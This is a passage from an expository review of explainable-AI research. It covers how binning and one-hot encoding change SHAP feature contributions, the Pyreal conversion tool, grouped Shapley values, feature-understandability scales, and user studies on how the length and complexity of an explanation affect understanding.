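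A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. It adds half a point to a loan applicant's score for each year of age. The average applicant is 45, so a 22-year-old's age contributes (22 − 45) × 0.5 = −11.5 points compared with the average. A transformation then replaces every age under 40 with 30 and every other age with 60. If half the applicants are under 40, the average is still 45, but the 22-year-old's contribution shrinks to (30 − 45) × 0.5 = −7.5. The model now treats the 22-year-old as 30, so an unusually low age becomes one that half the applicants share.

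The comparison group changes too, because the software calculates the baseline from other people, whose ages are now also in groups. Patel states the result exactly for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model:

$$\text{SHAP}(f \circ q,\ x,\ B) = \text{SHAP}(f,\ q(x),\ q(B))$$

Here *f* is the model, *q* is the binning step, *x* is the person and *B* is the group of people used for comparison. The left side is the explanation with the binning step placed in front of the model. The right side is the explanation of the original model, comparing a person with a binned age to other people with binned ages. The two sides are equal because the software invents cases by mixing values from the person with values from the comparison group, and binning the ages before or after this mixing gives the same result. Patel checked the equation on 12 people and found no difference between the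 two sides.

SHAP is therefore still correct when the contribution falls from 0.99 to 0.37, but it is explaining how the model handles a slightly different person in a slightly different population. The explanation misleads when someone presents it as the reason for a decision that the model made using the exact age.

A simple check can miss the problem. Hwang and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its contributions added up to the yes-or-no outcome the model had predicted. Both explanations of this person passed, although one made age the main reason and the other ranked four features above it.

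### How large is the effect?

Hwang and colleagues also report that age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking in some cases. These cases came from a separate experiment in which they trained a new model for each way of grouping ages, so the shifts partly reflect real differences between models. The dataset had only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Binning and one-hot encoding together can therefore produce a much larger shift than a reader would see in a list of eight whole features.

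Patel's results for an unchanged model are less alarming. The experiment used older census data, 120 people and six ways of grouping ages, and kept each categorical feature whole in the explanations. Grouping ages into three ranges of equal width typically changed age's contribution by about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with about a tenth of a point for ten ranges. The three most important features usually stayed the same under every grouping. A reader who only wants to know the main reasons would probably notice no difference, but one comparing the exact sizes of contributions could be misled.

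Binning age changed the yes-or-no prediction for at most 5.8% of people, and the model's overall accuracy barely moved. Yet with three equal-width ranges, 94% of people kept the same yes-or-no prediction while age's contribution changed by more than SHAP's normal variation between runs. A developer who checks only the model's accuracy after binning will miss this. Patel tested one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, so the size of these changes may be quite different elsewhere.

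SHAP software usually relies on random samples, so its explanations can vary between runs. In Patel's experiment this variation was small, and binning changed age's contribution by 2.4 to 59 times as much. For LIME, the change from binning exceeded the variation between runs under only two of the six groupings. But SHAP can also vary widely. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a rejected credit application twice, using the same model and data, and got two lists whose top three features had nothing in common. It is worth rerunning the original explanation before blaming a transformation for a change.

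Filling in missing values can also alter contributions. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared several imputation methods in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* and found that the choice of method could change the SHAP values. The method that gave the most accurate predictions did not necessarily give the most accurate contributions. Training XGBoost, a popular kind of model that accepts missing values, directly on incomplete data could also seriously distort the explanations.

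The choice of features or groupings can make an influence look smaller than it is. Hwang et al. and Zytek et al. both warn that someone could use this to hide discrimination.

### Who needs the model-ready form?

The interpretable form isn't better for every reader. Zytek and colleagues describe developers as mainly wanting to maximise a model's performance and understand the features it uses. Pyreal, software described in a later paper, can leave explanations in the model-ready form for engineers who want to improve a model. In the Pyreal survey, people with more data experience and no background in real estate rated that form slightly more useful on average, at 3.01 out of 5 compared with 2.73 for the interpretable form. The preference was not very firm, however. When a new group saw both forms side by side, the more experienced participants chose the interpretable one in 61 of 80 comparisons.

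Ratings are a poor guide to what a developer needs when dealing with a particular fault. In the pneumonia data, "Heart rate: not recorded" would be a better label for a doctor. But a developer needs to see the zero, because it shows how the dataset represented patients with no recorded heart rate and why the model learned nothing about normal heart rates.

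## Can an explanation be put back into familiar terms, and does that help?

Readers who are not looking for a fault in the model mostly want explanations in familiar terms, such as bedrooms, euros and neighbourhoods. Pyreal computes the explanation first and then converts it into such terms. Another approach is to train the model on features that readers already understand, which leaves less to convert.

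### Pyreal's four forms of the data

Zytek and colleagues distinguish four forms the same data can take, which they call feature spaces. Their example is the location of a block of houses.

| Form | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The form in which the data arrives | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | What the model needs to make a prediction | neighborhood_is_oceanview = True |
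| Algorithm-ready | What the explanation method needs | Neighbourhood: Oceanview |
| Interpretable | What the reader finds most natural | Neighbourhood: Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The algorithm-ready form is for methods that create cases by mixing values, as SHAP does. It keeps neighbourhood as a single feature, so every created block lies in exactly one neighbourhood. Some of the four forms are often identical. Most explanation methods take model-ready data, so Pyreal gives them that form by default.

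Pyreal produces an explanation in five steps:

1. It converts the original data to the algorithm-ready form.
2. It runs the explanation method, converting cases to the model-ready form whenever the method needs a prediction.
3. It undoes, in the finished explanation, the steps that made features harder to interpret.
4. It applies any steps that make features easier to interpret, such as replacing coordinates with the name of a neighbourhood.
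5. It converts the case's own values to the interpretable form and shows them beside the contributions.

The third step uses what the researchers call inverse explanation transforms. For one-hot encoding, the transform combines the contributions of the yes/no columns into a single contribution for a feature such as ocean proximity.

Without Pyreal, a developer has to write new code whenever the data preparation or the explanation method changes, which makes mistakes more likely. The Pyreal paper prints the program a developer would need to make one chart without Pyreal. That program mistakenly deletes the one-hot columns just before the line that adds them up.

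### Undoing each step

Pyreal handles both feature contributions and example-based explanations, which show the reader similar or slightly altered cases. The paper lists how Pyreal converts both kinds after each of five common data steps.

| Data step | Feature contributions | Example cases |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Add up the contributions of the columns | Turn the columns back into a category |
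| Standardisation | No change | Restore the original units |
| Feature selection | Give each dropped feature a contribution of zero | Show "any" as its value |
| Binning | Give the exact value the contribution of its range | Show the range |
| Combining categories | Give the original category the contribution of the broader one | Show the broader category and what it covers |

Standardisation is easy to reverse because only the displayed value changes, but the rule for binning can mislead. For example, the loan model replaced every age under 40 with 30 and every other age with 60. A 22-year-old's age contributed −7.5 points, so the converted chart would read "Age: 22, −7.5". That contribution stays the same until the applicant turns 40, when it becomes +7.5, but the applicant might expect the penalty to shrink a little with each birthday.

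Combined categories cause the same problem. If a developer has merged nurses and midwives into "health worker", a line reading "Occupation: midwife, +3" suggests that the model treats midwives separately, when it receives the same value for nurses. Printing the broader category beside the original would solve this, but it wouldn't show how merging changed the contribution. When Hwang and colleagues merged racial categories before training a model, the average contribution of race fell.

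Some steps have no inverse. If an online student's "participation" score combines video watching and homework, and the score contributes +6, the reader can't tell from that number how much came from each. Pyreal then either skips the step or stops converting, depending on whether later steps can work without it, so the reader may get an explanation that is only partly converted. A developer who needs separate contributions can treat the score's formula as part of the model and run the explanation method on the raw measurements.

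Missing values are another problem, because no conversion can recover a measurement that nobody took. Pyreal's example code marks imputation as a step that makes the data more interpretable, but the caption below it describes imputation as making the data less interpretable. As printed, the code would show the estate agent filled-in values with no warning. Unmarked values like these confused the satellite experts in the group's earlier project.

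A neighbourhood name is more familiar than coordinates, but it can hide a lot of detail. In the paper's comparison program, the contribution of "neighbourhood" is the sum of the contributions of latitude and longitude. The model used the exact coordinates, so two blocks in the same neighbourhood can have different contributions, and neither is the effect of the neighbourhood itself. The label can also be wrong, and an agent who sees only the name can't tell. The paper's opening example places latitude 37.73 and longitude −122.41 in San Bruno, but that point is in the south of San Francisco, about ten kilometres north of the city of San Bruno.

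### When adding up the columns gives the wrong total

Adding up one-hot contributions is exact for a linear model if the software fills gaps with values from people in general. Each column then contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the column's average, whatever the other columns contain. This is why the two smoking columns in the previous section always added up to −2.

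Other models can combine features so that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose that a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes/no questions, adds $90,000 to the price of a block only if three things are true:

- the block is not inland (column A1)
- the block is near the bay (column A2)
- the median income is high (feature B)

The software explains a high-income block near the bay by comparing it with a low-income block inland. To keep the arithmetic simple, the $90,000 counts as a payoff of 1. The payoff appears only when A1, A2 and B all have the high-income block's values.

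SHAP introduces the three values in every possible order and gives the payoff to whichever value completes the set. There are six orders, and each value comes last in two of them, so each gets 1/3. Adding the two ocean proximity columns gives that feature 2/3, while income gets 1/3. If the software treats ocean proximity as a single value, there are two orders and each value comes last in one, so ocean proximity and income get 1/2 each.

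| | Ocean proximity | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute separately, then add | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Merge, then compute | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |

The first method makes location look twice as important as income only because a developer stored location in two columns. Both methods' contributions add up to the prediction, so checking the totals won't reveal the problem. The results differ because the first method invents impossible blocks. If the software has introduced A1 but not A2, the block is neither inland nor near the bay, and if it has introduced A2 but not A1, the block is both. Merging the columns first avoids this.

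The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose that an effect appears only when *k* columns of a category and *m* outside features are all present. The Shapley value divides the effect equally among the players, so the category's share is

$$\frac{k}{k+m}\ \text{after adding,} \qquad \frac{1}{1+m}\ \text{after merging.}$$

The two shares are equal only if *k* = 1 or *m* = 0. An effect that joins a single column with income therefore causes no error, and neither does one that involves only the category's own columns. Errors arise when two or more columns combine with something outside the category. A model usually contains many such effects, and their errors may partly cancel.

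If the software fills gaps only with values from similar people, adding the columns' contributions can give the wrong total even for a linear model. For example, a loan model might use only income, although the data also has the columns "homeowner=yes" and "homeowner=no". Homeowners tend to earn more, so learning that an applicant owns a home raises the expected prediction by 6 points. Either column provides this information, and neither adds anything once the income is known. With income and the two columns as three players, each column comes first in a third of the orders and gets 2 points, for a total of 4. If home ownership is a single player instead, it comes first in half of the orders and gets 3 points.

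### Research on grouped features

Several papers have criticised adding up the contributions of encoded columns. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, call it "generally not justified and false". They prove that treating the columns as one player recovers exactly the contribution the category would have had without any encoding. This also corrects the contributions of the other features, such as income in the house-price example. In their simulation, the summed contribution of a category often had a different sign from the true one, so a reason in favour could appear as a reason against. The simulated model had strong interactions, because the category set the weights of all the other features.

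The result was milder on census data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a model on marital status, type of employer, race and education. Adding and merging ranked the features differently for 10% of 5,000 people, who might include someone contesting a decision. For one person, education was important with adding but unimportant with merging.

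Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that merging features into groups first gives the same result as adding up their Shapley values afterwards if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They see no reason to prefer adding, which also takes longer. With 50 features in five groups, merging first shrinks the exact calculation by a factor of more than ten trillion.

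*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) uses the strongest wording, calling it "a common misconception" to add the encoded columns. It recommends the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that the Owen value first divides the credit among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. In the house-price example, income would get 1/2 and each of the two columns 1/4. An estate agent needs only the total for ocean proximity, so merging is enough, though the finer split could help a developer.

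A developer can bundle the data preparation and the model into one program that takes the original categories, and then explain that program. Hwang and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of how SHAP explanations vary between runs. SHAP treats occupation as one feature from the start. This approach is slower because the developer has to use a general version of SHAP instead of the faster ones designed for particular kinds of model.

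Pyreal can do the same through its algorithm-ready form, but by default it explains the model-ready columns and then adds up those explanations. Zytek and colleagues do not mention the difference between adding and merging. They leave a formal check to future work, and that check would have to cover this difference.

### Did people find the converted explanations more useful?

The Pyreal team recruited 94 people through Prolific, a website that finds study participants. Thirty of them had worked in real estate. Participants rated their experience with data science, statistics or AI from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as high.

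Each person saw five charts about house prices and five about whether a student would pass a Portuguese course. Some were bar charts of a single prediction, and others were scatter plots of one feature's contributions across the dataset. Each person saw one topic in the interpretable form and the other in the model-ready form, so nobody could use the interpretable charts to decode the model-ready ones. Participants rated the usefulness of each chart from 1 to 5 and wrote what made it more or less useful.

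| Participants | Interpretable form | Model-ready form |
|---|---|---|
| Little data experience (28 people) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience (36 people) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate workers (30 people, house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

People with little data experience, the readers Pyreal is meant for, rated the interpretable charts clearly higher than the model-ready ones, calling 40% of them very or extremely useful, compared with 20%. Their average rating for the interpretable charts was still only 3.06, about the middle of the scale. If everyone in the first two groups gave the same number of ratings, their combined averages are about 2.87 and 2.74, a small difference. The paper reports no significance tests for any of these comparisons.

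The written comments are more convincing. Among people with little data experience, 23 explained what made a model-ready chart less useful, and 21 of them had trouble with the features or their values. "What does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" one asked. Only nine people in this group reported confusion about features in the interpretable charts, mostly because they wanted more detail. One person wanted the coordinates because the neighbourhood name did not give an "accurate location".

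The real-estate workers were used to thinking about individual homes, but the dataset describes blocks of houses. One worker couldn't see why a house would have 190 bedrooms. Conversion couldn't solve this problem because the number was already correct and in ordinary units, but the worker misunderstood what the model was predicting.

In a second study, 20 new participants saw both forms of each chart side by side and chose the more useful one. The 12 people with little data experience preferred the interpretable form in 110 of 120 pairings, or 92%. The eight with more experience preferred it in 61 of 80, which is 76.25%, although the paper prints 75.25%. These margins are far larger than those in the ratings. Participants could easily see the contrast between the two forms and could use the clear chart to understand the obscure one. The test therefore shows which version people would choose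 from the two, but not how well they manage with only one.

None of the participants had to answer a question that was scored right or wrong, predict what the model would do, or make a decision. A contribution that Pyreal had added up wrongly would have looked as clear as a correct one and might have received the same rating. The interpretable charts also changed several things at once, including names, units, one-hot columns and coordinates, so the studies can't show which conversion helped most.

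The researchers found one hint of deeper understanding. Seven comments on the interpretable charts questioned the model's reasoning, such as "Median income has too great impact on price prediction", compared with one comment on the model-ready charts. People can hardly object to the weight of a feature they don't recognise. But nobody checked whether the objections were correct, and the readers who made them may have been wrong about house prices.

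### Measuring which features people understand

If developers can find out in advance which features readers understand, they can build the model from those. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire for this purpose in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements about a numerical feature or nine about a categorical one. A feature's score is the average of its ratings.

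| Part of the scale | Numerical feature | Categorical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and measurement | I understand the units; I can tell a high value from a low one; I know what it measures; I know what it represents; I could easily find a definition | I understand how someone assigned the categories; I understand their order; I could verify the category; I understand all possible values; I know what it represents; I need no help to understand it |
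| Relation to the outcome | It should help predict the outcome; it is important for the outcome; it is fair for it to influence the outcome | The same three statements |

The researchers refined the statements through interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. They then asked 1,440 people to rate features from hiring, lending and medicine, such as credit score and tumour stage. They used half of the participants' ratings to find which statements belonged together and the other half to check the result. The two-part grouping of the statements fitted the second half well on most measures. One measure for the numerical scale missed the usual threshold, which the researchers attribute to the small number of statements and the form of the data.

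This shows the questionnaire is consistent, but not that people understand the features they rate highly. They may be overconfident or reluctant to admit confusion. The score also mixes understanding with approval. The researchers rejected a focus-group member's suggestion to ask about fairness as unrelated to understanding, yet the finished scale asks whether the feature's influence is fair. Someone could know exactly what "gender" means and still give it a low score in a hiring model.

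The two parts resemble the distinction Zytek and colleagues drew between understandable and meaningful features. The parents' missing birth dates, which puzzled a child welfare screener, might score well on the first part and badly on the second. Knowing which part lowered the score would help a developer, because better wording can clarify the units but won't make an irrelevant-looking feature seem relevant.

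### Choosing features before training

In *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, July 2026), the group next used the scale to choose features for two models, one predicting which customers would leave a phone company and one predicting from medical measurements who smokes. In autumn 2025, 54 people rated the features, and each feature got about 13 or 14 ratings.

The researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the ten most informative features, then kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained other models on the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on the two possible outcomes. Difficulty is the understandability score reversed, so 1 is easiest and 5 is hardest. A random forest is a model that combines many decision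 trees.

| Prediction and model | Accuracy, five most informative | Accuracy, five easiest of the top ten | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the company, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | 2.15 → 1.84 |
| Leaving the company, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | 2.06 → 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | 2.56 → 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

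Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points at most, and in one case it rose slightly. In the smoking model, waist measurement, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes. This approach also has an advantage over hiding difficult features after training, because the model uses only the features in the explanation.

Some of the ratings were odd. In the phone data, the feature rated hardest was whether the customer had a partner. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people were unsure how the data recorded it. But the ratings also covered whether a feature should influence the prediction, and people may have seen no reason why having a partner would make someone change phone company.

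Understandable features did not guarantee a clear explanation. One customer's explanation mentioned that the contract was not month-to-month or one-year, but a reader would want to know which contract the customer had. The model had received the contract types as one-hot columns, one for each type. The researchers suggest merging such columns before writing the explanation, but warn that this would make it less faithful. That is true if a reader needs to know which columns the model used. But if the software merges them before computing the contributions, the explanation still correctly describes how the model responds to contract type.

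Some of the numbers look wrong too. One explanation called monthly charges of 165.83 below average, while an explanation in the group's next paper, based on the same dataset, called charges of 96.05 above average. The researchers had standardised the numerical features before training, so an error in converting them back is a likely cause. Both explanations were easy to read, and a customer would have no reason to doubt either.

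The July study judged its explanations by the scores of their features and by how they looked to the researchers, without testing them with readers. The group ran a test with readers in September and reported it in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). They first collected new ratings, about 30 for each feature. Then, instead of always starting from ten features, they cut the list where importance dropped off, leaving nine features for the phone data and eight for the smoking data. They again kept the five that people understood best.

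In one part of the test, 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the other part, 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with more understandable features in 185 of 300 pairs for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data, both significantly more than chance.

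As in the Pyreal studies, the advantage was much clearer when people compared two versions directly, possibly because people use rating scales very differently. Differences between participants accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in the phone ratings and 80% in the smoking ratings, which makes a small improvement hard to detect. The two versions also shared some features, three of the five in the smoking data. Rossberg and colleagues again measured only what people felt they understood, leaving tests of actual comprehension to later research.

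Accuracy again barely changed between the two sets of five features, but five may be too few for the smoking model. A random forest using all 24 features averaged 83.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.5% for one using the five understandable features. The comparison is rough because the two forests had different settings, and the phone data showed no such loss. Still, limiting the number of features to keep an explanation short may reduce accuracy far more than choosing features people understand.

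## Do more features make an explanation harder to use?

Limiting a model to five features can make it less accurate, as it may have done with the smoking data, so it matters whether people find short explanations easier to use. In most experiments, people take more time with longer explanations. Whether they also understand less depends on the task, and in some experiments people given longer explanations understood more.

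### Why extra features might cause trouble

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s to improve teaching. Laws of UX's *Cognitive Load*, an introduction for designers, divides cognitive load into intrinsic and extraneous. Intrinsic load is the effort of absorbing relevant information while keeping track of a goal. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help anyone understand. In a loan explanation, weighing income against debt is intrinsic load, while reading past forty features that contributed nothing is extraneous. A designer can remove those features from the explanation and the reader loses nothing, but removing the need to weigh income against debt would mean leaving out some of the reasons.

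Sweller built partly on the work of George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Several pieces of information can count as one item if the reader already knows them as a group. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Miller's limit applies to what people hold in memory. Readers can look back at a chart, so the limit doesn't imply that a chart should have at most seven bars.

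Memory becomes a problem when the reader has to combine the bars. Suppose eight features contribute +5, −3, +8, −6, +2, −4, +1 and −2. To find out whether the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against, the reader has to keep a running total through seven steps to reach +1, and one sign error makes the total wrong. Two features require only one step. If the explanation gives the model's weights instead of contributions, the reader also has to multiply each weight by the feature's value.

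Extra features can also distract. In a table, a contribution of 0.1 takes up as much room as a contribution of 14, and a reader who stops to wonder about the smaller one may overlook something more important, including facts about the case that the model ignores.

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they rely on response times, mistakes and people's own ratings of difficulty. For example, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) measured load, performance and time separately in 271 prospective physicians. Separate measures matter because an explanation can take longer to read without causing more mistakes.

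### A model with two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on the number of features. The researchers recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model.

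The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight features. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. The rest of the participants had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on the ordinary apartments in the test.

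Participants practised on ten apartments and then moved on to new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in estimating the real price |
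|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were much better at guessing the model's prediction. They had little to work out, since the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including those who saw only examples and no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

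However, the simpler model did not lead to better decisions. People who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people with eight hidden weights, and their price estimates were about equally accurate. The group that saw eight weights had slightly larger errors in both experiments. In the second, the gap between the best and worst groups was $4,000, about 3% of the average price. Having any model made far more difference than which version people saw. For ordinary apartments, participants would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

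These results are about a model that uses few features, not a display that shows only some of a model's features. Someone who knows the constant and both weights of a two-feature model can calculate its prediction exactly. Someone who sees only the two largest weights of an eight-feature model can't, because the other six features also affect the price. Hiding those six would shorten the display without giving the reader the advantage that the two-feature group had.

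The participants also saw weights, whereas a SHAP chart shows contributions, which the software has already multiplied out. Eight contributions are probably easier to use than eight weights. The models also differed in more than the number of features. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have thought this was a mistake. Those with the two-feature model could see six facts that it didn't use, and may have thought it too crude. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention both possibilities.

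### Missing the model's mistake

The researchers ended the test with an apartment that the model priced far too high, to see which participants would notice. The apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weight for bathrooms might have helped them catch the mistake. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The number of features had no strong effect here, so seeing the weights made people's estimates worse even when there were only two.

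The researchers thought the weights might have distracted people from the odd layout, or that people might have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was in front of them when they estimated the price. In the second case, those who understood the model well would have guessed a high number and then stuck close to it.

In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants priced every apartment before they saw a model, and the harm from showing the weights disappeared. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and left out the guessing step. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants again did worse if they saw the weights, but with it there was no significant difference.

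Anchoring on a guess is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, since nobody made a guess in the fourth experiment. The results fit the idea that people overlooked the layout, but the warning also told them to take the layout into account, which might have corrected the mistake whatever its cause. The researchers attribute the mistake to information overload. In the 2021 version, they specify that they mean visual overload, which affects what people notice on a screen, rather than load on working memory.

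If the researchers are right, shortening the list may not help much, because two weights were already enough to distract people. They suggest asking people for their own estimate first and pointing out when a case is unusual, either of which may help more.

### Longer explanations and new concepts

Lage and colleagues varied the length of an explanation more systematically. They used rules instead of feature contributions, for example that an alien wants spices or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is nodding on a sunny day. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could bring prior knowledge to the task. They recommended food in half of the experiments and medicines in the other half.

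The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

The explanations had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. A new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concept was named and defined on its own line than when its conditions were spelled out wherever they applied. Repeating the same condition in several lines had no clear effect. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier account of this research, also found that naming new concepts slowed people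 down.

People took longer over the more complex explanations and rated them as harder to use, but none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies with time limits or instructions to answer quickly, accuracy was much lower, so a longer explanation might well cause mistakes when people are in a hurry. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the recruits based on practice questions, probably including many who would have struggled most.

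The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would alter the answer than to say what the system would recommend, and they got more of these what-if questions wrong. Lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

The figure of one second per line may not hold for feature contributions, because a reader can scan a list of rules for the one that applies and skip the rest, while every contribution is part of the total. If it did hold, reading the child welfare table that screeners found too long, which had more than 400 lines, would take almost seven minutes, about as long as a team spent on a whole case.

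Developers who shorten a list by merging features may make it slower to use. Replacing hours of video watched and homework attempts with "participation" removes a line, but the reader may have to learn what the new feature means. If the effect were similar to that in the alien experiments, one new concept would take as much time as five or six extra lines. It should take much less time for course staff who already think in terms of participation, just as "FBI" is one item to someone who knows the agency. Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts and name this as a question for later research.

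### The shape of each feature's effect

The number of features is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to read when the features are drawn in different ways. A generalised additive model (GAM), such as the pneumonia model with the misleading heart-rate curve, learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has more parts to follow than a straight line, so three such curves may be harder to read than six straight lines.

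COGAM, a method by Abdul and colleagues, uses this difference. It combines a full GAM with a sparse linear model, which has only straight lines and leaves some features out. The developer can choose how much visual complexity to allow, and COGAM keeps the bends that matter most for accuracy while simplifying the others. It simplifies them while fitting the curves, so the chart isn't a smoothed drawing of a more complicated model. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the researchers checked their measure of complexity by comparing the number of visual pieces in a chart with the time people took to read it.

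In the study, COGAM could reduce cognitive load without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding to the load. Some of the detail in a full GAM therefore takes effort to read and is of almost no use to readers. But the simplest chart, which showed single weights, wasn't best for every purpose, because the people who saw it did worst on what-if questions.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2025) studies the same problem with 57 participants. One of its measures is the number of kinks in a curve, the points where the curve changes direction. A developer could use a measure like this to compare charts with the same number of features.

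### When people learned more from longer explanations

A small 2013 study is the best-known evidence against keeping explanations short. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained a music recommender to its users and varied how truthful and how complete the explanations were. Stumpf, a co-author, reproduces the design and main results in *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible*.

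The recommender chose artists by looking at people with similar tastes, and chose songs with a group of 100 decision trees. Participants got one of four sets of explanation sheets:

| Version | Reason given for a song | Similar listeners used to explain an artist | Confidence shown | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and complete | A sample of the actual trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
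| Medium on both | One tree that approximates all 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Truthful but incomplete | A sample of the actual trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but less truthful | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

People given the truthful and complete version had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and only people in this group correctly described how the system selected songs. Most of those given the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the complete version to overload people and the medium version to work best.

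Completeness alone doesn't seem to have been enough. People with the complete but less truthful version had the same flow chart, but none of them described the selection process correctly. Perhaps the single-feature rule gave them too simple an idea of how the system chose songs. Such a short, memorable rule would make the wrong idea harder to give up.

The study apparently had only about 17 participants, or roughly four for each version, since two transcripts made up 12% of the data. Each person's score was their number of correct statements about the system minus their number of incorrect ones, so people who had received more facts had more correct things to say. They also had more chances to be wrong, but only one person with the fullest version got anything wrong in the questionnaire after the task. The results are a good reason to doubt that a medium amount of information is always best,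 but they can't establish the point at which an explanation contains too much.

In a related study, Cheng and colleagues asked 199 people to try to understand a university admissions algorithm. Some interfaces showed the algorithm's inner workings, and some let people change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. Both approaches improved comprehension. The interactive approach helped more but took longer, and neither changed how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions.

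This seems to contradict the apartment experiments, in which people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions. The different tasks may explain this. Cheng and colleagues asked people only to learn how an algorithm worked, while the people pricing apartments had to do arithmetic with the weights, estimate a price, and notice an implausible number of bathrooms at the same time.

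More detail can also increase people's trust in a system without giving them better reason to trust it. In a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, clinicians decided whether to accept a computer's suggested diagnoses in eight cases. One version showed all the information associated with a diagnosis, and another showed a selection. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, very detailed explanations raised trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations prevented this but lowered trust. A clinician might see a long list of reasons as a sign of careful work, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

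### Newer studies of richer explanations

In their house-price study, Collaris and colleagues compared a plain bar chart of SHAP values with two more elaborate charts, the waterfall plot and the force plot. A force plot puts all the contributions in one row, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

In the first of its two experiments, 267 people each saw two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether features raised or lowered the price, and how their contributions combined. The researchers expected the two more elaborate charts to help, at least with questions about combining contributions.

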